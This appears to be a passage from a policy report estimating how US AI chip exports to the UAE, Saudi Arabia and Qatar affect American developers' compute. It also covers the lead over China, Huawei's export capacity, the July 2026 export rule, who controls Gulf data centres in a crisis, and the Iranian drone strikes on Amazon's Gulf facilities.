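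### From a lost share to a delay

A lost share of compute can be expressed as time. If American compute grows by the same factor every year and a fixed fraction of it goes abroad, developers still reach any given level, but later:

**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − L)) ÷ ln(g)**

If American developers lose a share L of their compute, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, making up the loss takes ln(1 ÷ (1 − L)) ÷ ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With L at 5 percent, developers have 95 percent of the compute they would have had, so their compute must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.053, to make up the difference. If compute triples each year, that takes about 17 days.

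| Lost share (L) | Compute grows 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 17 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 42 days | 35 days | 24 days |

The first column of delays uses the growth in AI chip sales. The last uses the growth in compute used to train the largest language models, which Epoch estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth was faster partly because developers devoted more chips to each model and trained for longer, which they can't keep doing indefinitely. If growth in chip sales slows, the same loss causes a longer delay. If sales grew 1.5-fold a year, losing 5 percent would mean a delay of 46 days.

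The formula uses shares of American supply, but the table gives shares of world supply. The United States has been receiving 78 percent of new compute, so converting raises each share by a bit more than a quarter. The 500,000 chips a year promised to the UAE then equal 6 to 8 percent of American supply. If American developers would otherwise have received all of those chips and could use none of them in Abu Dhabi, the delay at 2.5-fold growth is 24 to 34 days. If they lose only the fifth that goes to G42, the delay is 5 or 6 days. The chips approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 would cause a delay of 3 to 5 days, even if American developers lost all of them.

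These results assume that exports take the same share of chips every year. After a single large sale, the share shrinks as new chips arrive. If total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, a one-time loss of 5 percent falls to 2 percent, and the delay falls from 20 days to 8. The formula measures the delay in reaching a given amount of compute, which isn't the same as the delay in building a given AI system, since algorithms, talent and data matter too.

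### The lead over China

A delay of a few weeks matters more if the American lead is short. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress puts the lead in AI capabilities at around 6.5 months, or nearly 200 days. This estimate deserves some caution because Heffernan is relaying it for a financial news site. If it is right, the whole UAE promise would shorten the lead by 12 to 17 percent in the worst case, and the 2025 approvals by about 2 percent.

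The institute's reasoning suggests that even these estimates may be too high. It found that American developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would put them about 13 months ahead if Chinese developers couldn't train their models on the output of American ones (distillation). At 2.5-fold growth, the delay formula would convert the same advantage into three years. If the ratio of 13 months to three years also holds for small differences in compute, the UAE promise would cause a delay of 9 to 12 days, compared with 24 to 34 under the formula.

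Distillation cuts the 13-month lead by about half, or around 200 days, according to the institute. That is many times the delay from any of the Gulf deals. American developers could protect more of their lead by making their models harder to copy than by keeping every chip in the United States, if such protection works. Leaders who expect a close race might still want to do both.

### When an average misleads

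The calculations so far assume that American developers share the loss evenly, but it could fall mostly on one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or at most 1.3 million each if they had equal amounts. The 175,000 H100-equivalents approved for G42 and Humain are about 1 percent of the world total, but 13 percent of one such developer's compute. If that developer bore the whole loss, it would fall behind by about eight weeks instead of four days.

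Such a concentrated loss isn't very likely. A developer short of chips can outbid others or rent from a cloud company, and five of those companies own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Google relies largely on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well. Exports of Nvidia chips therefore most affect developers that depend on Nvidia and have no cloud business. Long contracts can make this worse by leaving few chips for anyone who needs more at short notice.

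Location also matters, because chips constantly exchange results during training, and this is much faster inside one data centre than between cities. Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a developer that opens a record-sized site with a fifth of its chips missing is about ten weeks behind. Losing the same number of chips across dozens of small sites that answer customers' questions would have little effect.

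Not all of the largest sites are in the United States today. Kiplinger's list ranks one in Johor, Malaysia, fifth in the world, with capacity equivalent to 584,000 H100s. That is more than three times the amount approved for G42 and Humain combined in 2025.

The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have more than 5 million H100-equivalents if G42 and its partners filled it with Blackwells, and could have considerably more with Vera Rubins. The Blackwell figure would roughly match Stargate New Mexico, which Epoch expects to be the largest data centre in the world in 2030. A campus of that size might have only a few percent of the world's compute by 2030 and still be one of the few places able to train the most advanced models. The first 200 megawatts would have about half a million fewer H100-equivalents than the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana has today.

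## What would have happened without the deals

Without the deals, the Gulf would still have received some chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42 roughly 75,000 chips over three years, a quarter of its reported share of the UAE framework. That is more than twice the 35,000 the Commerce Department approved in 2025. G42 was not clearly better off than under the old rule until July 2026, when it gained the right to import chips without a licence.

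Gulf companies could also have run chips in the United States, which requires no export licence. G42 was already doing this when the two governments announced their framework. SemiAnalysis lists a 10-megawatt data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, alongside the New York campus. Without the deals, Gulf companies would therefore still have obtained chips, but fewer and more slowly, and American developers can have lost only the difference between that supply and what the deals provided.

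### Chips or electricity

How many chips American developers lost depends largely on which ran short first, the chips or the powered buildings to run them in.

Chip production is slow to expand. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a few other companies supply the memory that sits beside each processor. A shortage at any stage limits how many chips Nvidia can sell. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed a bill stating that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that American buyers were waiting many months. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) includes no figures for either claim.

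That autumn, the largest buyers seemed to be limited more by power or space than by chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that power might be the bottleneck and that chips could become one later. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power for several years, but not really short of chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes both to argue that Washington worries too much about chips. Both statements are now more than a year old, and Jassy had said the bottleneck could change.

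Waits for power are still long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues published the estimates below in June 2026, taking some of them from the International Energy Agency and industry analysts.

| What a developer waits for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A large data centre in the UAE | 22 months |
| A large data centre in the United States | 24 months |
| A large data centre in the United Kingdom | 34 months |
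| A large data centre in South Korea | 40 months |
| A large data centre in Germany | 42 months |
| A grid connection, United States overall | 1–3 years |
| A grid connection, Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| A large transformer, North America | Over 2 years, sometimes 5 |
| A large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more |

The times for data centres run from when a developer has its permits and a plan for power to when the first chips start working. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. The UAE figure excludes any delay from the war with Iran.

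American developers have avoided the longest waits for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, mostly with gas turbines. This can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner. Turbines helped OpenAI switch on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. Companies accept the extra expense because delays are expensive too. In the Carnegie model of a 100-megawatt data centre, a three-month delay costs the American site $178 million over its lifetime, slightly more than doubling the price of turbines would. An 18-month delay costs $877 million.

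This workaround is becoming harder to use. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of turbines, has sold its entire output through 2028, and on-site generation works better for hundreds of megawatts than for the gigawatts that developers now plan. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. The 24-month estimate for the United States assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas, so a halt to approvals there would matter more than a halt in a state that developers already avoid.

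Epoch AI's figures suggest that few chips were piling up in warehouses at the end of 2025, as they might have been if electricity were the only limit. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. Cumulative sales were growing 2.6-fold a year, so an average lag of just under three months between sale and first use would explain the whole gap. Shipping and installation might take about that long.

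However, power could have been scarce even without a stockpile of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a company without a building doesn't order them. They expect this to change as developers sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, which could leave chips in storage when a site runs late.

An extra chip is still useful to a company without spare power, since the company can remove old chips and use their electricity for new ones. By Humain's figures, a Vera Rubin chip needs as much power as 1.4 Blackwells and does the work of about 2.2. Replacing Blackwells with a Vera Rubin in a data centre without spare power therefore gains the work of about 0.8 Blackwells, or 35 percent of what the chip would add in one with spare power. Few companies would discard Blackwells so soon, but many have older chips due for replacement.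 Replacing those would gain more, though the newest chips may need different cooling.

### Other buyers

Some of the chips would have gone to other countries. The European Union has promised up to five large data centres with around 100,000 AI chips each, which together would take as many chips as the UAE framework provides in a year. India is offering data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday. But these buyers are also short of buildings. More than a year after the EU announced its programme, nobody had begun construction. In Mumbai, the American company Colt took six years from buying the land to begin operating a 100-megawatt site.

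China has far more demand. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that suppliers had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, a similar chip. Tencent could buy 150,000, half from each maker, and Alibaba could buy 75,000.

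If each of the 879,000 chips counts as one H100, which is a little low, they have nearly as much computing power as the 370,000 newer chips that the United States has agreed to let G42, Humain and Qatar (QAI's home country) import. The 879,000 chips would have raised China's compute by almost a third.

Almost none of the more than 879,000 AI chips approved for China seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

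China could not legally have bought the Blackwells that went to the Gulf. But if Nvidia had been free to use the same factory capacity for H200s, some of that capacity might have gone to chips for China. Representative Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, warned in January 2026 that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States in AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). By the critics' own reasoning, a chip going to Shenzhen instead of Abu Dhabi would have been worse, but Washington could prevent that without selling to the Gulf.

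Under the rule behind most of these approvals, anyone applying since January 2026 to sell H200s to China has had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. BIS evidently accepted that the United States could spare hundreds of thousands of chips. Either chips weren't scarce in early 2026, or the agency didn't examine the applicants' assurances very closely. The H200 was also an older model by then, so a surplus of H200s would be weak evidence about the supply of Blackwells. The conditions Commerce announced for G42 and Humain in 2025 covered security and reporting and did not mention priority for American customers.

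### A range for the displacement rate

The displacement rate is the product of three fractions: the share of the exported chips that Nvidia would have made anyway, the share of those chips that American companies would have bought, and the share of the bought chips that they could have switched on without a long delay. The values below are judgements for 2026, informed by the evidence above.

| Fraction of exported chips | Low | Middle | High |
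|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia would have made anyway | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| American companies would have bought | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| They could have switched on promptly | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Displacement rate** | **0.30** | **0.54** | **0.81** |

The first fraction is high because factories had fixed most of their 2026 output before the chips for the Gulf were shipped, and another buyer would have taken the chips from a lost order. The starting estimate for the second is 78 percent, the share of new compute that went to the United States in the first half of 2026. It could be higher because American companies also run data centres abroad, so a company short of power in Virginia might still want the chips. The third is the least certain. Jassy's and Hood's remarks support a lower estimate, but the short lag between sale and first use and the option of replacing older chips support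 a higher one.

A displacement rate of about one-half would also halve the delays calculated earlier. If American developers lose only the fifth of the UAE framework's chips that goes to G42, their delay would fall from five or six days to about three. Counting only chips that would have gone directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would lower the rate much further, since those three used at most a quarter of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. But developers also rent from cloud companies, so they can lose compute when Microsoft or Oracle gets fewer chips.

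By 2028 the first fraction should be smaller, because chipmakers will have had three years to expand in response to orders announced in 2025, and some of the chips for the Gulf will exist only because the Gulf ordered them. The third could rise or fall, depending on whether American power supply keeps up with demand, which is unclear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centres worldwide will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. If power stays short, the three fractions might be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.4, for a displacement rate of 0.15. If new power plants and faster approvals leave chips as the main limit, they might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, for a rate of 0.77. A middle estimate for 2028 is about 0.4.

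These averages don't show the large differences between months. If a developer's data center opens in March but its chips don't arrive until June, the developer loses three months of use of each late chip, regardless of market conditions over the full year.

### American buyers first

Banks and Warren's bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have determined case by case whether exports displaced sales to American buyers. Under the September 2025 text, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to certain countries would have had to announce the price and quantity publicly and give American buyers at least 15 business days to claim the chips on the same terms. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, expected the sale to cause none, and was not offering foreign buyers a better price. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

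The bill was aimed at China and probably would not have changed the Gulf deals. The certificate applied to sales to countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo and to "countries of concern", which the bill defined as countries hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed state. It would have applied to sales to the UAE only if the Director of National Intelligence had concluded that the UAE hosted, or intended to host, such a facility.

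Applying the same procedure to Gulf exports would have produced better evidence on displacement than any now available. If no American company had claimed a batch meant for Abu Dhabi, exporting those chips would have displaced little. Many claims would have supported the scarcity view, although some might have come from companies with no building ready to house the chips.

The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it (Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025). Amazon and Anthropic also supported it, and Meta and Google took no position (Business Recorder's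 *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, 2025).

Amazon and Microsoft asked for priority in buying chips within weeks of telling investors that they lacked power or space. They may have expected chips to become scarce again, as Jassy had hinted. But the bill would also have held back Chinese cloud competitors such as Alibaba and Tencent, so Amazon's and Microsoft's support for it is weak evidence of a chip shortage.

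The White House lobbied against the bill. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it in September, and the administration worried that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition and was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips.

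If Nvidia was right about its customers, the certificate would have been easy to sign. Brookings gives better reasons to worry. A foreign buyer has little incentive to negotiate a price when an American buyer can take the chips at the last minute, and public notices would reveal Nvidia's prices to rival chipmakers. The version the Senate passed also required sellers to predict any backlog over the following 12 months, and officials could easily dispute those predictions with hindsight. Amazon and Microsoft, which both donate to Brookings, took the opposite position.

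Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for Nvidia over some of its largest customers.

A year later, at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill to require that. Banks's new proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to this year's defence bill, which still has to pass. The act would ban sales to countries of concern instead of placing them behind American buyers, but it would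 not put American buyers ahead of Gulf ones.

### Whether Huawei would have filled the gap

The administration partly justified the deals by saying that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States didn't. In 2025, China almost certainly would not have sold the Gulf anything near the quantities promised in the deals. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reports that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's AI chips, made about 200,000 of them in 2024 and was on course for 400,000 in 2025.

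Even if each of those 400,000 chips matched an H100, which overstates their power, together they would have equalled 160,000 Blackwells. That is about a third of the 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE, and exporting them all would have left none for China. In May 2025, Malaysia announced the first planned use of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which involved 3,000 chips.

SemiAnalysis, which supported the deals, agreed that Huawei lacked the capacity to export. It thought this was the reason to act quickly, so that the Gulf would adopt American hardware before China had anything to sell. That argument is more defensible than the administration's, but it makes the deals a precaution against a future competitor, and they could have waited a year or two if the competitor was that far off. The Commerce Department had also made Huawei's chips riskier to buy by issuing guidance the same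 week that treated using them anywhere in the world as a breach of American export controls.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production in 2026 is still only 1 to 2 percent of American production. If the same ratio holds for computing power, and world supply has kept growing at the pace described earlier, China will make 300,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents this year, equivalent to roughly 130,000 to 340,000 Blackwells.

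On these figures, China could not supply enough chips to replace the whole UAE framework, but it might be able to replace those that Washington has actually authorised. To match the 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025, Huawei and its domestic rivals would have to export between a tenth and a quarter of a year's output. Beijing could decide that gaining a customer in Abu Dhabi justified exporting that much.

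Supplying the Gulf would mean taking chips from Chinese developers, who want many more than they can get. Suppliers sought permission to sell 3.4 million American chips in China in six months. Those chips have about four times the computing power of China's annual output, even by the higher estimate. Some suppliers may have asked for more than they expected to sell, so real demand was probably lower, but the gap is very large. China also has enough electricity and land to run every chip it can make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It therefore has no spare chips to place in the Gulf, and having such a surplus was one of the conditions under which Mowshowitz would have accepted a deal.

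The strength of this argument depends partly on American policy towards China. If the 879,000 approved chips had reached Chinese companies, they would have equalled one to three years of China's own production, and Huawei could have exported more without leaving its customers at home short. Stopping those sales keeps Huawei's chips in China. If the American government sells H200s to China, it strengthens the same competitor it cites as the reason to sell Blackwells to Abu Dhabi.

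By 2028 China may have more AI chips to export, even if it falls further behind the US. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall from up to 4 percent of Nvidia's to about 1 percent. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, that smaller share would still be over 50 percent more compute than Huawei produces today. Huawei could then supply several projects the size of G42's 2025 allowance, but it couldn't equip a 5-gigawatt campus without giving up most of its home market.

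Smaller sales can still win customers. Just Security suggests that China might offer modest clusters of Huawei chips running Chinese models such as DeepSeek, to get countries used to its technology. An announcement much larger than Malaysia's would suggest that China was overcoming American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Those restrictions may tighten, since one of the bills attached to the defence package would further limit equipment sales and require the Dutch company ASML to get American permission before servicing some of its machines in China.

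Brookings predicts that within a decade China will have enormous amounts of electricity and computing power. If so, the claim that China would fill the gap may become true in the mid-2030s. But in 2025, the Gulf's realistic alternatives were to wait for American chips, buy fewer of them, or run them in other countries.

### Where the Gulf's money would have gone

Gulf funds were investing in American AI before the deals, including in OpenAI and the Stargate Project. MGX is also putting money into a French data-centre project worth more than $30 billion, although France cannot grant export licences for Nvidia chips. The funds were evidently investing much of this money to earn returns from AI, wherever they could find them.

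According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, the UAE had to match its spending at home with investment in the United States, which effectively doubled the price of the hardware. That overstates the cost, because the American investment buys a stake in a data centre that earns income, and Abu Dhabi may have intended to make it anyway.

The general rule that the US government was considering in March 2026 would apply a similar requirement only to the largest orders. Buyers of 200,000 or more GB300-class chips would have to invest in American data centres and might have to accept inspections. Orders between 1,000 and 200,000 would need advance approval, and smaller ones would follow a simpler process. QAI's 100,000 chips would fall below the investment threshold, although Qatar's total of 300,000 would exceed it.

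Gulf money adds more compute when chips are plentiful and investors are cautious. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a data centre. If chips are scarce, only the money spent on the other 20 to 30 percent, which covers buildings, cooling and power, would clearly ease a bottleneck.

SemiAnalysis thought investors were cautious in 2025. It argued that the big American companies had the cash for more data centres, but their finance chiefs would not build until demand was certain, even though existing sites were very busy. Gulf funds could accept lower returns and more risk, so their money could plausibly add to what American companies spend. But the American companies' spending has since become very large. Another $20 billion a year from the Gulf, if all of it were new, would add 3 percent to the $670 billion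 that the largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

Other investors could probably have replaced much of the Gulf's investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Smaller cloud companies with weak credit are the most likely exception, since they may not have found another lender as patient. On this evidence, most of the Gulf's money would have come anyway or been replaced, and the deals' main financial effect was to speed up some of it.

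Access to the Gulf could reduce construction in the United States. Just Security warned in 2025 that companies able to build in Abu Dhabi would push less for faster permits and more electricity at home. This is hard to test, since the companies have kept building in Texas while signing contracts in the Gulf. But if an American permitting reform failed for lack of corporate support, developers would lose far more compute than Gulf investment is likely to add.

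## Who could use the chips in a crisis

If AI progress suddenly became very fast, an American developer could start using some of the exported chips within days, but it would be unable to use others. The company that paid for the chips in a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Doha is only one of several parties with some control over the site.

### Owner, operator, host and supplier

The owner of the chips collects the rent and decides in the long run what happens to them. The operator runs the machines day to day. Its staff choose whose programs get computing time and can move a customer off a machine within hours. The host government makes the law for the site, so its courts and security services can order the operator to hand over data or shut down. The United States controls the supply of new chips, so it has far more power over data centres that still need chips than over those that already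 have them.

Qatar's agreement shows how easily a data centre's owner can be confused with its operator. The Wall Street Journal described 200,000 of the chips as going to data centres owned by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote only that American companies would operate the sites, so a Qatari fund could still own the buildings. For a developer that needs chips quickly, the operator matters more than the owner, because the operator can reassign chips without selling anything.

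Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, so a developer in a dispute with G42 over access to the chips couldn't expect the host government to be neutral.

CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign companies keep their data under their own country's law even when the servers are in the Gulf. This would protect a developer from a local court order but would do less in an emergency, since the host's police would still control access to the building.

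### American sites, rented capacity and state companies' chips

A data centre that an American company runs for itself is the easiest to redirect. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry a model with 5 terabytes of weights there in just over an hour. Removing existing customers would take longer. A cloud company's Gulf sites serve local banks, ministries and businesses under contract, and the company would probably offer a developer its spare machines long before it removed any of those customers.

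The developer might not need to evict them, because it could free chips at home by moving more of the work of serving its own customers to the Gulf. That would take days or weeks, and its best model could stay in the United States. But the move could free only the chips that this work uses at home.

Whether a developer could use the chips also depends on the work. Copies of an automated researcher can run fairly independently of each other, so a developer could start them wherever it found free chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them, and a site built to serve customers may not have those links. Within weeks, a developer could more easily use a Gulf data centre to run extra automated researchers than to train their successor.

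A developer that already rents capacity from G42 or Humain can change what it runs there almost at once, if its contract allows this, but one without a lease has to start negotiating. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take 20 percent of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, had still not signed a lease sixteen months after the campus was announced.

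The Saudi example is no further along. Humain's planned 500-megawatt data centre for xAI would be xAI's first outside the United States, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). At 2 kilowatts a chip, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for Humain in 2025 would use about a seventh of its power capacity.

Chips that G42, Humain or QAI keep for their own use are the hardest for the United States to get. In an ordinary year, an American developer might rent them, since these companies want foreign customers. But if compute were about to determine which countries led in AI, Gulf governments would have their own reasons to keep the chips. Washington could offer future chips or military help in exchange, but such an agreement would be hard to reach within weeks.

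### The July 2026 rule

Until July 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to almost anyone in the UAE. On 10 July, BIS exempted a list of recipients but kept the general requirement, according to the text of the rule in the Federal Register.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces | No licence needed | None |
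| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | None |
| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | Licence needed | None |

Public discussion has concentrated on G42, but the exemption for government agencies, unlike G42's, has no end date. Like the other exemptions, it also has no limit on quantity. Any chips that the Emirati armed forces bought for themselves would be almost useless to an American developer in a crisis.

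Anthropic is the most prominent developer missing from the list, though it uses chips from Amazon and Google, both of which are on it. Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. Five weeks is quick for a regulator, but a developer would notice the delay if an AI takeoff lasted months.

BIS says in the introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. But under the wording of the note attached to the list, their exemption expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice, so becoming American may not be enough on its own.

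A change of nationality would give American courts and regulators more power over G42's parent company, and so over the operator of its data centres. But Emirati law would still govern the sites, and Emirati guards would presumably still protect them.

BIS also wrote that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". This is the same concern as the displacement rate, but the rule does nothing specific to address it. It gives American buyers no priority and sets no test for whether exports are slowing construction at home. BIS could act on the concern in April by letting G42's exemption lapse.

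Critics thought the United States had given up too much. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what it had received in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals*, wrote that the administration had given away all its leverage.

That overstates the change, because BIS adopted the rule without asking for public comment, under an exemption for export controls, and could presumably reverse it in the same way. But before July, exports to the listed recipients needed officials' approval, and now they go ahead unless officials decide to stop them. In a fast-moving crisis, with the government's attention elsewhere, that difference could matter a lot to the UAE.

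Saudi Arabia is still under the older system, so the United States can withdraw Humain's licence without changing any regulation. June Park told EnterpriseAM that this access "may be ephemeral".

Qatar's position is between the two, because Commerce has promised to authorise a set number of chips through 2028 but has given Qatar no general exemption. The agreement has security requirements for physical and remote access, and operators must check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance. Neither Qatar's published terms nor the July rule gives American developers the right to use the chips first in an emergency.

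### Revoking a licence after delivery

Revoking a licence stops future shipments. It can also prevent the owner from passing on chips already delivered, because American rules cover re-exports and transfers within a country as well as the original sale. If the UAE lost its special status, G42 couldn't lawfully pass its chips to another Emirati company without permission. But G42 could keep running the chips, because that requires no American licence.

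Washington has more power if someone breaks the rules. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide to the July rule, explains that American law bars anyone who knows of a violation involving a controlled item from dealing with that item. A supplier that learned G42 had diverted its chips would probably have to stop repairing them, and the data centre would lose capacity over months as parts failed. This threat is much weaker if Washington has simply changed its mind about an owner that obtained its chips lawfully and kept to the terms.

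A second BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, goes further in regulating how data centres use chips after delivery. An operator that begins renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must get a licence, even if the chips are already installed. But the penalty for existing operators that don't comply is a restriction on future exports to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so Washington's leverage again comes mainly from the supply of new chips.

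The US government can cut off AI models much faster than computing power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off worldwide. Even companies and public agencies in allied countries got no notice.

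A similar order could cut off a Gulf data centre from the best American models within days, although its owner could switch to a Chinese model that anyone can download. The order could also hurt American developers, who might need a licence to run their own models in Abu Dhabi if Emirati technicians counted as foreign persons with access to them. Without a licence, American law rather than Emirati law would stop the developers from using the chips there.

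### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). The company urged customers to move their work to other regions.

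A ceasefire stopped the fighting in April, but 37 of Amazon's cloud services in the UAE were still disrupted on 30 April. The company had suspended billing and expected repairs to its data centres to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

Amazon's Bahrain region fared worse, going offline entirely in April when a second group of facilities failed. Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahraini data centre and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

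On 15 September Amazon announced that some of the losses were permanent. In one of its three UAE zones, each a separate group of facilities, it could not restore data and resources stored only there. It was still working on the other two. It also could not restore anything stored only in its Bahrain region. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. These details come from Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

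Amazon had divided its regions into zones so that one failure wouldn't stop the service. In Bahrain, the damage spread across several zones, which was more than this design could withstand. A large training cluster has less protection of this kind because its chips need to be close together. The strikes came before the Abu Dhabi campus had any capacity running, so nobody knows how an AI campus would fare.

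Keeping copies of its models elsewhere protects a developer from losing the models, but not from losing the chips. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can move work from a damaged site to another country with relative ease. That was true for many of Amazon's customers in 2026. It might not be true in a takeoff, because every working chip in the world would probably already be in use.

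Further attacks are possible. On 12 October, PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) carried an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, under a headline that named data centres and AI sites as targets. He repeated the threat to CNN on 29 November and claimed such strikes would cause an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. According to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026), experts CNN interviewed doubted this but thought the Gulf states could suffer heavy losses.

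Rezaei's threat was conditional on a new American attack. But the ceasefire is fragile. Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East* reports that an American naval blockade continues and that Rezaei said Iran was preparing to break it. His threat shows that Iranian leaders understand how valuable these sites are to the United States. The more American developers relied on them in a crisis, the more Iran would gain from hitting them.

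Emirati officials have hinted at underground data centres, and defences against drones are another option, but both would add to the cost. The fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers common at data centres already cost $5 million to $20 million, according to security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM, and they do nothing against drones. Soliman sees no reason for the war to halt construction, since Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack, though Ukraine isn't trying to host some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

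### Brookings and CSIS on the risks of location

A CSIS analysis published shortly before the war anticipated much of what happened. In it, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin warned that Iran and its allies, which had attacked pipelines and refineries in earlier conflicts, could also attack data centres. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil facilities and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production.

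They also pointed to the power stations and undersea cables that data centres depend on. In 2024 four cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A data centre that lost its cables could continue a training run but would struggle to serve customers abroad, so this risk matters most for a developer that has moved its customer work to the Gulf.

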